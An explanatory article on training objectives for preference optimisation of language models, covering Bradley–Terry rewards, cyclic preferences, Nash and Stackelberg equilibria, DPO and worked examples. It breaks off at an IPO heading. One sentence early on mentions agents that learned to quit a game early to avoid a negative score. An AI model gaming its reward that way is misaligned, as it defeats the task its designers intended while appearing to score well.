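# Training objectives for preference optimisation from pairwise feedback and their Nash equilibrium properties

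## Pairwise preferences and the game between two policies

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually after fine-tuning on example answers. The training objective specifies what to maximise, which loss to use, and whose responses to train on. These choices determine whether training moves the model towards the optimum of a learned score, a Nash equilibrium of a game between two models (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone), or neither.

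*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of inferring an agent's objective from comparisons of its behaviour to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The alternative was to write a numerical reward by hand, but hand-written rewards tend to have loopholes. Some agents, for example, learned to quit a game early to avoid a negative score. For open-ended text, nobody knows how to write such a reward. People can recognise an acceptable answer far more easily than they can define one, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, and comparing answers only requires them to recognise it.

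### Comparisons and preference probabilities

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. Some projects have annotators rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs. The judge can also be a language model that receives both answers and a question about which is better. Judges disagree with one another, and one judge may answer differently on another day, so the basic quantity is a probability:

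P(y ≻ y′) = the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y′ for the given prompt.

By definition, P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so a response compared with itself has P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. The notation omits the prompt because each calculation concerns a single prompt.

A preference probability measures how often judges prefer y, but not how strongly. Halpern and colleagues note that if each annotator supplies a single comparison, a value of 1/2 can come from an indifferent population or from one split evenly between two camps with strong and opposite views. Many developers also discard the vote share and keep only the majority winner for each pair, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 produce the same label.

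### Policies, rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

A policy π is the model's distribution over responses: π(y) is the probability that it produces y. The reference policy μ is a fixed distribution from which training should not stray far, usually the model as it stood before preference optimisation began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the straying:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), summed over responses y.

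It is zero when the two policies agree, grows as π moves probability onto responses that μ rarely produces, and is infinite if π uses a response that μ never produces.

The usual route from comparisons to a trained model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer first assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a numerical reward r(y) and

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

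The reward function r is a neural network trained to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the other. In the second stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy π to maximise its expected reward minus τ·KL(π, μ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The Bradley–Terry assumption restricts which preferences can be represented. The inverse of σ is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), so under the model the logit of P(y ≻ y′) equals a difference of two rewards, and logits add along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7, the odds multiply to 4 × 7/3 = 28/3, and P(A ≻ C) must be 28/31, about 0.90. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that no reward can represent a cycle, because r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) force r(A) > r(C).

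### How consistent judges produce a cycle

Cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three judges, each of whom has a complete ranking of three responses (here X, Y and Z).

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Z | X | Y |
| Judge 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Judge 3 | X | Y | Z |

Suppose three judges rank X, Y and Z. Judge 1 ranks them Z, X, Y from best to worst, judge 2 ranks them Y, Z, X, and judge 3 ranks them X, Y, Z. A randomly drawn judge then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each with probability 2/3, although no individual judge has cyclic preferences.

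Voting theorists have known for centuries that majority preferences can be cyclic even when each voter's ordering is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) credits the observation to Ramon Llull and its formal statement to Condorcet. It applies the idea to language models as judges, proposing that their cyclic choices may come from a mixture of individually consistent orderings.

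Such mixing can only create cycles of limited strength. Any judge with a strict ranking agrees with one or two of the three statements "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X". Averaged over judges, the three probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, a condition called the triangle inequality. The three judges above reach the upper limit, with 3 × 2/3 = 2. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, report that for up to five alternatives, if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, some population of consistent judges produces the data.

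### The preference game

Munos and colleagues dropped the reward and worked with P itself. In their approach a network takes two responses as input and estimates the probability that a judge prefers one to the other, which leaves room for cycles. Single responses then no longer have a score to maximise, but policies still have a win rate against each other:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summed over all pairs of responses.

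In the preference game two players each pick a policy. The first receives P(π ≻ π′) and the second P(π′ ≻ π), so the payoffs always add up to 1. The policy that Munos and colleagues seek is

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

the one whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. With no penalty in the payoffs this is the *original equilibrium*.

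A policy at the original equilibrium wins at least half the time against every other policy, as long as the same population of judges decides. This follows from the symmetry of the game. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can secure against every opponent. Because the roles are interchangeable, the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first is 1 − v. These two numbers are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, so v = 1/2.

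A response that beats each of the others with probability above one half is called a Condorcet winner. When one exists, the equilibrium policy always chooses it. Without a Condorcet winner, and without exact ties, the equilibrium policy must randomise over several responses (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*). Social choice theorists call the equilibrium policy a maximal lottery, a concept that goes back to Kreweras and Fishburn. Halpern and colleagues add that it is unique unless the margins contain ties.

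For the three judges above, the equilibrium gives X, Y and Z a third each. Munos and colleagues argue that this represents a divided population better than a reward model does. In a related example of theirs, three equally large groups also lead to an equal mixture. If one group shrinks slightly, the policy that maximises the reward puts all its probability on one response, and if the same group grows slightly, it puts all its probability on a different one. The equilibrium weights move only a little in either case. This smoothness is a mathematical fact, but the claim that the mixture is better aligned is a value judgement. One can doubt it because each user gets only one draw, and each of the three judges would receive his last-ranked response a third of the time.

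### A worked example

Let three responses form a less symmetrical cycle, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. Each entry below is the row response's win rate against the column response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These numbers define the same game whatever their source, but a population of consistent judges could not produce them. They add up to 2.1 along the cycle, and consistent judges can reach at most 2, so at least a tenth of the judgements must come from judges whose own preferences are cyclic. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* uses an equivalent condition for the repeated choices of a single person, animal or language model, P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1. These numbers violate it, because the left side is 1.1.

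Suppose first that a developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward anyway. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a reward that can be set independently for each response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data, which voting theorists call the Borda score. If the three responses appear equally often, A averages 0.567 and B and C 0.467 each, so A comes first. The ranking changes with how often each response appears. If C makes up 60% of the data and A and B 20% each, B leads with 0.56. If A makes up 80% and the others 10% each, C leads, also with 0.56. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a Bradley–Terry reward cannot reproduce P exactly, the fitted reward depends on the distribution of the responses that the judges compared.

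For the equilibrium, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. No single response can be the answer, because each one loses to another. A mixture of two fails as well: one of the two beats the other, so a player would shift everything to the stronger one, and the third response beats that. All three must therefore have positive probability. Then each must win exactly half the time against the mixture, since their average is the mixture's win rate against itself, which is 1/2, and none may exceed 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of the table leaves three short equations:

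- for A: 0.3b − 0.1c = 0, so c = 3b;
- for B: −0.3a + 0.2c = 0, so c = 1.5a;
- for C: 0.1a − 0.2b = 0, so a = 2b.

The probabilities stand in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3. The original equilibrium is A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. The check is direct:

- A wins 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5;
- B wins 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.5;
- C wins 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.5.

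In a cycle of three, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the most because A beats B by a large margin, which makes A worth playing, and C beats A. So A, which has the best average record under equal sampling, gets a third of the probability, while C gets half despite a mediocre record.

No opponent beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time, but the equilibrium isn't always the best choice against a particular opponent. Against a policy that always answers B, it wins only half the time, whereas always answering A would win 80%. A developer who only wants to beat one known model therefore has a better option.

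### The regularised game

A designer seldom wants the original equilibrium without qualification. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for holding on to the reference policy: the estimate of P is more accurate for responses like those in its training data, and μ may already be known to be safe. They charge each player τ times its own KL divergence:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

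The equilibrium of this game is the *regularised equilibrium*, π_τ. It always exists and, for any τ above zero, is unique even when the original game has ties. The penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy, so there is only one best reply to any opponent; if there were two, their average would do better than either. In a constant-sum game, any two equilibrium policies would both be best replies to either one, so there can be only one.

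The penalty changes the guarantee. At equilibrium P_τ(π_τ ≻ π′) is at least 1/2 for every π′, and rearranging gives

P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ [KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(π′, μ)].

The regularised equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy that is at least as close to the reference policy μ as it is, but a policy further from μ may beat it. A large regularisation coefficient τ keeps the equilibrium near μ, while a small one lets the judges' preferences dominate. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) interprets τ as the designer's degree of belief in the source of the preferences, and notes that in practice people tune it by search.

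### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by its worst opponent:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂).

The two terms measure the same weakness from each player's side, so the gap of the original game equals 2w − 1, where w is the best opponent's win rate. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. Because the win rate is linear in the opponent's policy, there is always a best opponent that gives a single response every time, which makes the example easy to tabulate.

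| Policy | Best opposing response | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Always B | A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Always C | B | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C with 1/3 each | A | 0.567 | 0.133 |
| A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 | any | 0.50 | 0 |

Always answering A, the optimum of the reward fitted to equal sampling, has a larger gap than choosing among the three responses at random.

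For the regularised game, P_τ replaces P in the definition of the gap. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this form and calls a policy ε-approximate Nash when its gap is at most ε. A reported gap means little unless the game is specified, since a policy with zero gap in the regularised game will usually have a nonzero gap in the original.

### From the game to a training method

For a small set of responses, the equilibrium can be computed without training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) samples N responses to a prompt from an unchanged model, queries a preference model on every pair, and finds the equilibrium of the resulting table by linear programming. The solution covers only that prompt and those N responses. To make the model itself produce equilibrium answers to new prompts, a designer has to change its parameters through training,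 and the resulting policy depends on several design decisions.

The designer of a training method chooses a target, which may be the preference probability itself or another function of it, such as the logit. The designer also chooses the loss that gradient descent minimises, for example the logistic loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) or the squared loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO). The responses under comparison can come from a fixed dataset or from the model in training, in which case the data change whenever the policy does. The update rule, which produces each new policy from the last, determines whether the policies settle at the equilibrium or keep circling it. The designer must also choose approximations for all of these steps, because nobody can sum over every possible response or question every judge.

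## Choosing what to maximise: probability, logit or another function

Win rate weights equal gains in preference probability equally, so raising P(y ≻ y′) from 0.50 to 0.59 adds as much as raising it from 0.90 to 0.99. A designer can weight gains differently by applying a target function Ψ to each probability before averaging. If Ψ is the logit, the rise from 0.90 to 0.99 counts more than six times as much as the rise from 0.50 to 0.59.

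### Maximising against a fixed opponent

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a family of objectives called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). The opponent is a fixed policy ν, typically the one that produced the responses in the dataset. Training maximises

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π, μ), with y from π and y′ from ν,

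where Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The optimum has a closed form. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over the opponent's responses, and define

π_Ψ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

Up to a constant, the objective equals −τ KL(π, π_Ψ), so the best policy is π_Ψ. Compared with the reference policy, π_Ψ gives more probability to responses with a high g.

When Ψ is the identity, g(y) is the win rate of y against ν, and the objective is the policy's win rate against ν minus the penalty. When Ψ is the logit and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, each term is r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under ν. That average is the same for every y, so it cancels in normalisation. The optimum is therefore proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), which does not depend on ν and is also the optimum of RLHF.

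When preferences are cyclic, the formula depends on the opponent whichever function the designer picks. In the running example, P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6, and we assume that the opponent and the reference policy both choose uniformly.

| Response | Average probability | Average logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.567 | 0.327 |
| B | 0.467 | −0.180 |
| C | 0.467 | −0.147 |

Both targets favour A. At τ = 0.1, the identity gives A a probability of 0.58 and the logit gives it 0.985, but most of that difference comes from the scale of the two functions. Near 1/2, the logit rises four times as fast as the probability, so a fair comparison needs a τ about four times as large for the logit. At τ = 0.4, the logit gives A a probability of 0.63.

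The choice of opponent matters more here. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses the identity optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling policy and the reference policy, which separates the effects of the two policies. As τ shrinks, the optimum in the running example approaches A against an opponent that always answers B, C against one that always answers A, and B against one that always answers C. Even against an opponent that already plays the original equilibrium, the optimum is just the reference policy, because every response wins exactly half the time and g is therefore constant.

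Training against a fixed opponent therefore does not lead to the equilibrium, even if the designer knows the equilibrium in advance. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) starts from the same identity objective but draws fresh responses during training, so the opponent can change with the policy. We need the game to define what such training should aim for.

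### Using Ψ as the payoff of a game

Shi and colleagues study a preference game with no KL penalty, in which the first player tries to maximise the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) and the second tries to minimise it. For most choices of Ψ the two roles are not interchangeable, so the players can have different equilibrium policies, and the developer deploys the first player's. Shi and colleagues also assume that no two distinct responses tie at exactly 1/2, which always holds when an odd number of judges each cast one vote.

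They ask what Ψ must satisfy for the equilibrium to have three properties.

| Property | Meaning | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | If a Condorcet winner exists, the policy always gives it | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Mixed solutions | If no Condorcet winner exists, the policy uses more than one response | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
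| Smith consistency | The policy uses only responses in the Smith set | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. In the running example, it contains all three responses.

Condorcet consistency requires only that Ψ be strictly lower for a loss than for a tie, and at least as high for a win as for a tie. A first player who always gives the Condorcet winner then secures at least Ψ(1/2). If the first player's policy puts any probability on another response, an opponent who always gives the winner keeps the average value below Ψ(1/2). Every strictly increasing function meets the condition, and so do some that are not increasing, such as one that assigns a higher value to a 60% win probability than to a 90% one.

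For mixed solutions, suppose that the first player copies the opponent's policy. Each pair of responses then comes up equally often in both orders and contributes the average of Ψ(t) and Ψ(1−t). If that average is never below Ψ(1/2), the first player can guarantee at least Ψ(1/2). Always giving the same response can't guarantee this when there is no Condorcet winner, because the opponent can give a response that beats it.

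Smith consistency needs equality, which makes the game symmetric after a constant shift and fixes its value at Ψ(1/2). If a policy puts some probability outside the Smith set, the opponent can play the same policy with that part removed and the rest rescaled. Against this opponent, the part of the policy inside the set ties on average and the part outside loses, so the policy's expected payoff falls below Ψ(1/2).

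The conditions for mixed solutions and Smith consistency are exact only for functions that are continuous at 1/2. A step function that assigns one value to any majority win, a lower value to a tie and the lowest to any loss has both properties, even if the step from loss to tie differs in size from the step from tie to win. So the table would be wrong for a designer who keeps only the majority winner of each pair and uses unequal steps.

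Shi and colleagues also apply these results to errors in the preference model, treating the model's estimate as a function of the true probability. Condorcet consistency still holds if the estimate is always on the same side of 1/2 as the true probability, and equals 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. Smith consistency also requires the estimates for the two orderings of a pair to add up to 1. Several preference models in use do not guarantee this, since a network that reads two responses in order can give a higher estimate to whichever comes first.

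### Testing four functions

The identity and the logit both pass all three tests. For the identity, t + (1−t) = 1 = 2 × 1/2. For the logit, swapping the responses flips the sign, so the two values sum to 0, which is twice the logit of 1/2.

The logarithm, Ψ(t) = log t, is increasing and therefore Condorcet consistent, but it fails the condition for mixed solutions because t(1−t) is below 1/4 whenever t differs from 1/2. The failure is severe when the running example is extended with a response D that loses to each of A, B and C, but only by 49 to 51. Always answering D guarantees a payoff of at least log 0.49, about −0.713. An opponent who plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.256, 0.177 and 0.567 limits each of those three to −0.737. The first player's only equilibrium policy is therefore to answer D every time, although D loses to all the others. The logarithm penalises a heavy defeat far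 more than it rewards a heavy victory, which favours a response that never loses badly.

Squaring, Ψ(t) = t², has the opposite bias. The sum t² + (1−t)² is always at least 1/2, so solutions are mixed when there is no Condorcet winner, but it equals 1/2 only at t = 1/2, so Smith consistency fails. A counterexample adapted from the proof by Shi and colleagues uses six responses in two cycles of three. Within each cycle, every response beats the next with probability 0.8. Every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower cycle with probability 0.55, so the Smith set is the upper cycle. With squared payoffs, the average payoff inside a cycle is (0.64 + 0.25 + 0.04)/3 = 0.31, which is more than the 0.3025 that an upper response gets against a lower one. At equilibrium the first player puts about 6.5% of its probability on the lower cycle.

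| Ψ(t) | Condorcet consistent | Mixed solutions | Smith consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | yes | yes | yes |
| logit t | yes | yes | yes |
| log t | yes | no | no |
| t² | yes | yes | no |

All these results concern the unpenalised game. When τ is above zero, the equilibrium gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, including those outside the Smith set. The properties then hold only approximately and only for small τ.

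### Probability against logit

The tests do not decide between the probability and the logit, and the two give nearly the same policy on the running example. With logits in place of probability margins, the rule for a cycle of three still holds, so each response's weight is proportional to the logit of the contest between the other two. The logits are 1.386 for A over B, 0.847 for B over C and 0.405 for C over A. This gives weights of 0.32 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.53 for C, compared with 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 when maximising the probability itself. In the original game, the best opponent of the logit policy always answers B and wins only 50.9% of the time.

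With Bradley–Terry preferences, the payoff in the logit game is r(y) − r(y′), so the first player's average payoff is its own expected reward minus the opponent's. The opponent's choice shifts this average by the same amount whatever the first player does, so the best response is always to maximise expected reward. If a KL penalty also applies to both players, each player's best response is the RLHF optimum, which is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), regardless of the other's policy.

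Even when Bradley–Terry holds, the identity's optimum under a KL penalty, unlike the logit's, depends on how strong the opponent is. Suppose three responses have rewards 5, 1 and 0. Against an opponent that always gives the response with reward 0, moving from reward 0 to reward 1 raises the win rate from 0.50 to 0.73. Against one that always gives the response with reward 5, the same move raises it from 0.007 to 0.018. This dependence is a point in favour of the logit, because maximising win rate gives little incentive to improve against an opponent that already wins, or loses, nearly every time.

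The logit's drawback is that it is unbounded. Its slope is 1/(t(1−t)), which is 4 at t = 1/2, about 101 at 0.99 and about 1,001 at 0.999. If P(A ≻ B) in the running example were 0.99 instead of 0.8, and a preference model estimated it as 0.999, the error would move C's share of the equilibrium from 0.620 to 0.625 with probability payoffs and from 0.79 to 0.85 with logit payoffs. With logit payoffs, C's share tends to 1 as the estimate approaches 1.

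Such an error can change the winner when the opponent is fixed. Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **y₂** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **y₃** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **y₄** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

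Here y₄ is the Condorcet winner. Azar and colleagues report that DPO picked y₁ at τ = 0.1 and attribute this to the 0.99, but the logit target alone doesn't explain it. Against a uniform opponent, y₄ still has the higher average logit, at 0.82 to 0.60 for y₁. Raising the 0.99 to 0.999, however, lifts y₁ to 1.18 and puts it first, even though it loses to y₄ three times in four. The average probabilities barely change, and y₄ still leads by 0.69 to 0.50. y₄ also remains the solution of the game with logit payoffs, because the opponent can choose y₄ and no longer has to put a quarter of its probability on y₂.

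Small samples can make a preference look certain when it isn't. If 80% of judges prefer y to y′, five independent judges will all prefer y about a third of the time. The estimate is then 1 and the logit is infinite, so the optimum never produces y′, however large τ is. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's tendency to overfit to the combination of an unbounded target and the lack of a reward model. With the identity, the penalty still limits the policy when the estimated preference is 1. For example, with two responses, a uniform reference policy and a uniform opponent, the preferred response has a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

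A designer who wants the logit's behaviour in the middle of the range can cap it at both ends, for instance by treating every probability above 0.95 as 0.95 and every one below 0.05 as 0.05. The capped function still satisfies all the conditions in Shi and colleagues' table, but it no longer reproduces reward differences beyond the cap.

### Is win rate the only measure that counts?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which measures for evaluating a model follow from preference data alone. They call a measure *grounded* if it meets two requirements. For one prompt, one response and one competing response, the measure must be a strictly increasing function h of the preference probability. When the prompts, the model's responses or the competitor's responses come from a mixture, the measure must be the corresponding weighted average.

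The only measure that qualifies is the average of h(P(y ≻ y′)) against some competitor, called the h-win rate. The proof rests on the fact that a measure that averages over mixtures is fixed by its values on single prompts and single responses, where it must equal h of the preference probability. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset does not qualify, because it ignores how often the model would produce the responses it ranks. Average reward qualifies when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because it then equals the logit win rate plus a constant, but it may not qualify otherwise.

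The result rules out several popular measures, but it gives less guidance on what to maximise than its slogan that "win rate is the only evaluation that can matter" suggests. It allows any strictly increasing h, including the logit, the logarithm and the square, and gives no reason to prefer one. Zhang and Ranganath prove that when Bradley–Terry holds and there is no penalty, every such h has the same optimum, which is optimal against all competitors. When preferences are cyclic, the best response depends on the competitor, as in the running example, and the result also leaves the choice of competitor open.

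The requirement about mixtures is also restrictive. A grounded measure is an average over the model's responses, so a mixture can never score higher than the best single response in it. A developer who values variety, or wants protection against the worst opponent, can't express this in any grounded measure with a fixed competitor. The duality gap isn't grounded, because its opponent changes with the policy. Zhang and Ranganath also allow for games in which the competitor optimises too, and they suggest making each player's payoff the average of h applied to its own preference probability. When h is the logarithm, this game differs from that of Shi and colleagues because the payoffs no longer add up to a constant.

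Their experiments suggest that the function matters less in practice than how well the optimisation goes. They trained Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, on two preference datasets, using the identity, the logit and the logarithm as h. For each function, they tried four penalty strengths and three ways of estimating preferences. They used a trained judge to measure win rates over the starting model. Averaging the twelve results for each function gives the following.

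| Dataset | Identity | Logit | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpfulness and Harmlessness | 62% | 57% | 46% |
| OpenAssistant | 57% | 56% | 60% |

The order of the functions differs between the datasets, and statistical tests found no significant difference between any two of them. The final training loss, however, was strongly associated with the win rate. Even a perfect preference model brought no consistent improvement. The runs used one small model against a fixed competitor and estimated each average from a single sampled response, so they provide little evidence about which function is better once optimisation works well.

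### Why no payoff can match preferences

If 51% of judges prefer y₁ to y₂, the equilibrium of the unpenalised game is to answer y₁ every time, whether the payoff is the probability or its logit. Some researchers find this unfair to the other 49%. They propose the *preference-matching policy*, which under the Bradley–Terry model gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Here it would answer y₁ 51% of the time.

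Shi and colleagues asked whether some other payoff could have this policy as its equilibrium. They allowed the payoff for two different responses to be any smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, which is all that can be learned from comparing them under Bradley–Terry. The payoff for a response compared with itself must be a constant, and neither the function nor the constant may depend on the number of responses. No such payoff has the target policy as its unique equilibrium for every possible target.

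If the target policy gives every response some probability and is the only equilibrium, the opponent must do equally well with every reply. This must also hold after a little probability moves from one response to another, because the resulting policy is another possible target. Only a constant payoff meets these conditions, but it makes every policy an equilibrium. Shi and colleagues show that a suitable payoff does exist if it can depend on the number of responses, but for a language model that number is very large and unknown.

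The theorem does not cover the penalised game, where matching is possible in principle. With logit payoffs, Bradley–Terry preferences, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium is proportional to exp(r(y)), which is exactly the preference-matching policy. But a uniform distribution over all strings is useless as a reference. With a realistic reference policy μ, the equilibrium is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)), which mixes the judges' preferences with the reference policy's own probabilities. Whether developers should want matching is also debatable. It suits questions of taste better than questions of fact, where the model would repeat the judges' mistakes as often as the judges make them.

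### Letting one player move second

The mixed answers so far come from a game in which neither player sees the other's move. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a Stackelberg game instead, in which one player commits and the other replies. A leader policy π gives a response y. A follower policy ω reads the prompt and y, then gives a response y′ that should beat it. The leader maximises, and the follower minimises,

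E[P(y ≻ y′)] + τ_F E[KL(ω, ω_ref)] − τ_L KL(π, μ),

where ω_ref is the follower's reference policy and the two coefficients set each player's penalty. If both are positive and the leader's reference policy can produce every response, the solution is unique. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises, because a follower who sees the actual response leaves the leader nothing to hide.

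The leader then picks the response whose lowest win probability against any other response is highest. In the running example, A wins with probability at least 0.4 against any response, B at least 0.2 and C at least 0.3, so the leader answers A and the follower answers C. In the unpenalised Stackelberg game, maximising the logit or any other strictly increasing function of the probability gives the same result, because it preserves the order of the worst cases.

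The leader gives up the original equilibrium's guarantee. If it always answers A, it loses to C 60% of the time. If response D from the test of the logarithm is added, the leader answers D, because D's worst-case win rate is 49% and A's is only 40%. The leader's policy is thus Condorcet consistent but not Smith consistent, and it can choose a response that loses to every other response.

Pásztor and colleagues see the main benefit as the follower's ability to revise an answer that a user rejects. In their example, three equally large groups of judges have rankings that form a cycle, and the user belongs to one of the groups. Independent draws from the equilibrium policy include the user's favourite 56% of the time after two attempts and 70% after three. A leader followed by repeated follower replies reaches 67% after two and 100% after three, because the replies go through the whole cycle.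 Some of that advantage comes from not repeating an answer, since drawing from the same equilibrium without repetition would give the same two figures.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, Pásztor and colleagues used one network as both leader and follower. They added a request to improve the previous answer when it acted as follower. A preference model scored the leader level (50.3% to 49.7%) with a policy from Nash-MD-PG, Munos and colleagues' algorithm for approximating the regularised equilibrium. The follower beat that policy 59% of the time and its own leader 60.5% of the time, but it requires generating a second response.

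They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with a DPO model trained from the same starting point. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, and its length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
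|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 14.3 | 67.5 |
| Leader | 35.0 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| Follower | 44.6 | 34.5 | 61.9 |
| DPO | 33.4 | 40.2 | 75.2 |

The follower leads on the length-controlled measure, but DPO is ahead on the other two. The follower obeys explicit instructions less reliably than the starting model. The DPO model also learned from responses and judgements by stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

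## From target to loss: logistic and squared losses on fixed data

One way to maximise a chosen target is to sample responses from the model and score them throughout training, as RLHF does. DPO and IPO avoid this sampling by minimising a loss on a fixed set of judged pairs. Both losses come from the same formula for the best policy against a fixed opponent.

### The best response to a fixed opponent

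Against a fixed opponent ν, the best policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(g(y)/τ), where μ is the reference policy and g(y) the average payoff of response y. The formula follows from writing g(y) as τ log exp(g(y)/τ), which merges the average payoff and the KL penalty into one sum:

−τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (μ(y) exp(g(y)/τ))].

Dividing the denominator by Z, its sum over all responses, gives a policy π*. The objective then equals −τ KL(π, π*) + τ log Z, which is largest only when π = π*.

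Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it runs over every possible response. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, however, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Define the log-ratio gap

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y′)/μ(y′)),

which measures how much more training has raised the probability of y than that of y′. For the best response,

h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ.

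A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair must be π*. Computing h for a pair requires only the probabilities that π and μ assign to two known texts. The payoffs g are still unknown, and DPO and IPO use different methods to infer each pair's difference in g from the judgements.

### DPO: the policy as a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assume Bradley–Terry preferences and use the reward r as the payoff. The equation above then gives r(y) − r(y′) = τh(y, y′), and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

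P(y ≻ y′) = σ(τh(y, y′)).

The policy now predicts the judgements by itself. Fitting it by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of

−log σ(τh(y⁺, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that the judge chose and y⁻ is the other. This is the loss for training a reward model, with τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) in place of r(y). Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward.

Each gradient step raises log π(y⁺) and lowers log π(y⁻), weighted by τσ(−τh). The factor σ(−τh) is 1/2 at the start, when π = μ. At τ = 0.1 it falls to 0.27 when h reaches 10 and to 0.007 when h reaches 50, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly or barely separates. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this weight could cause the model to degenerate. In their tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or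 outperformed RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### IPO: how binary labels recover win rates

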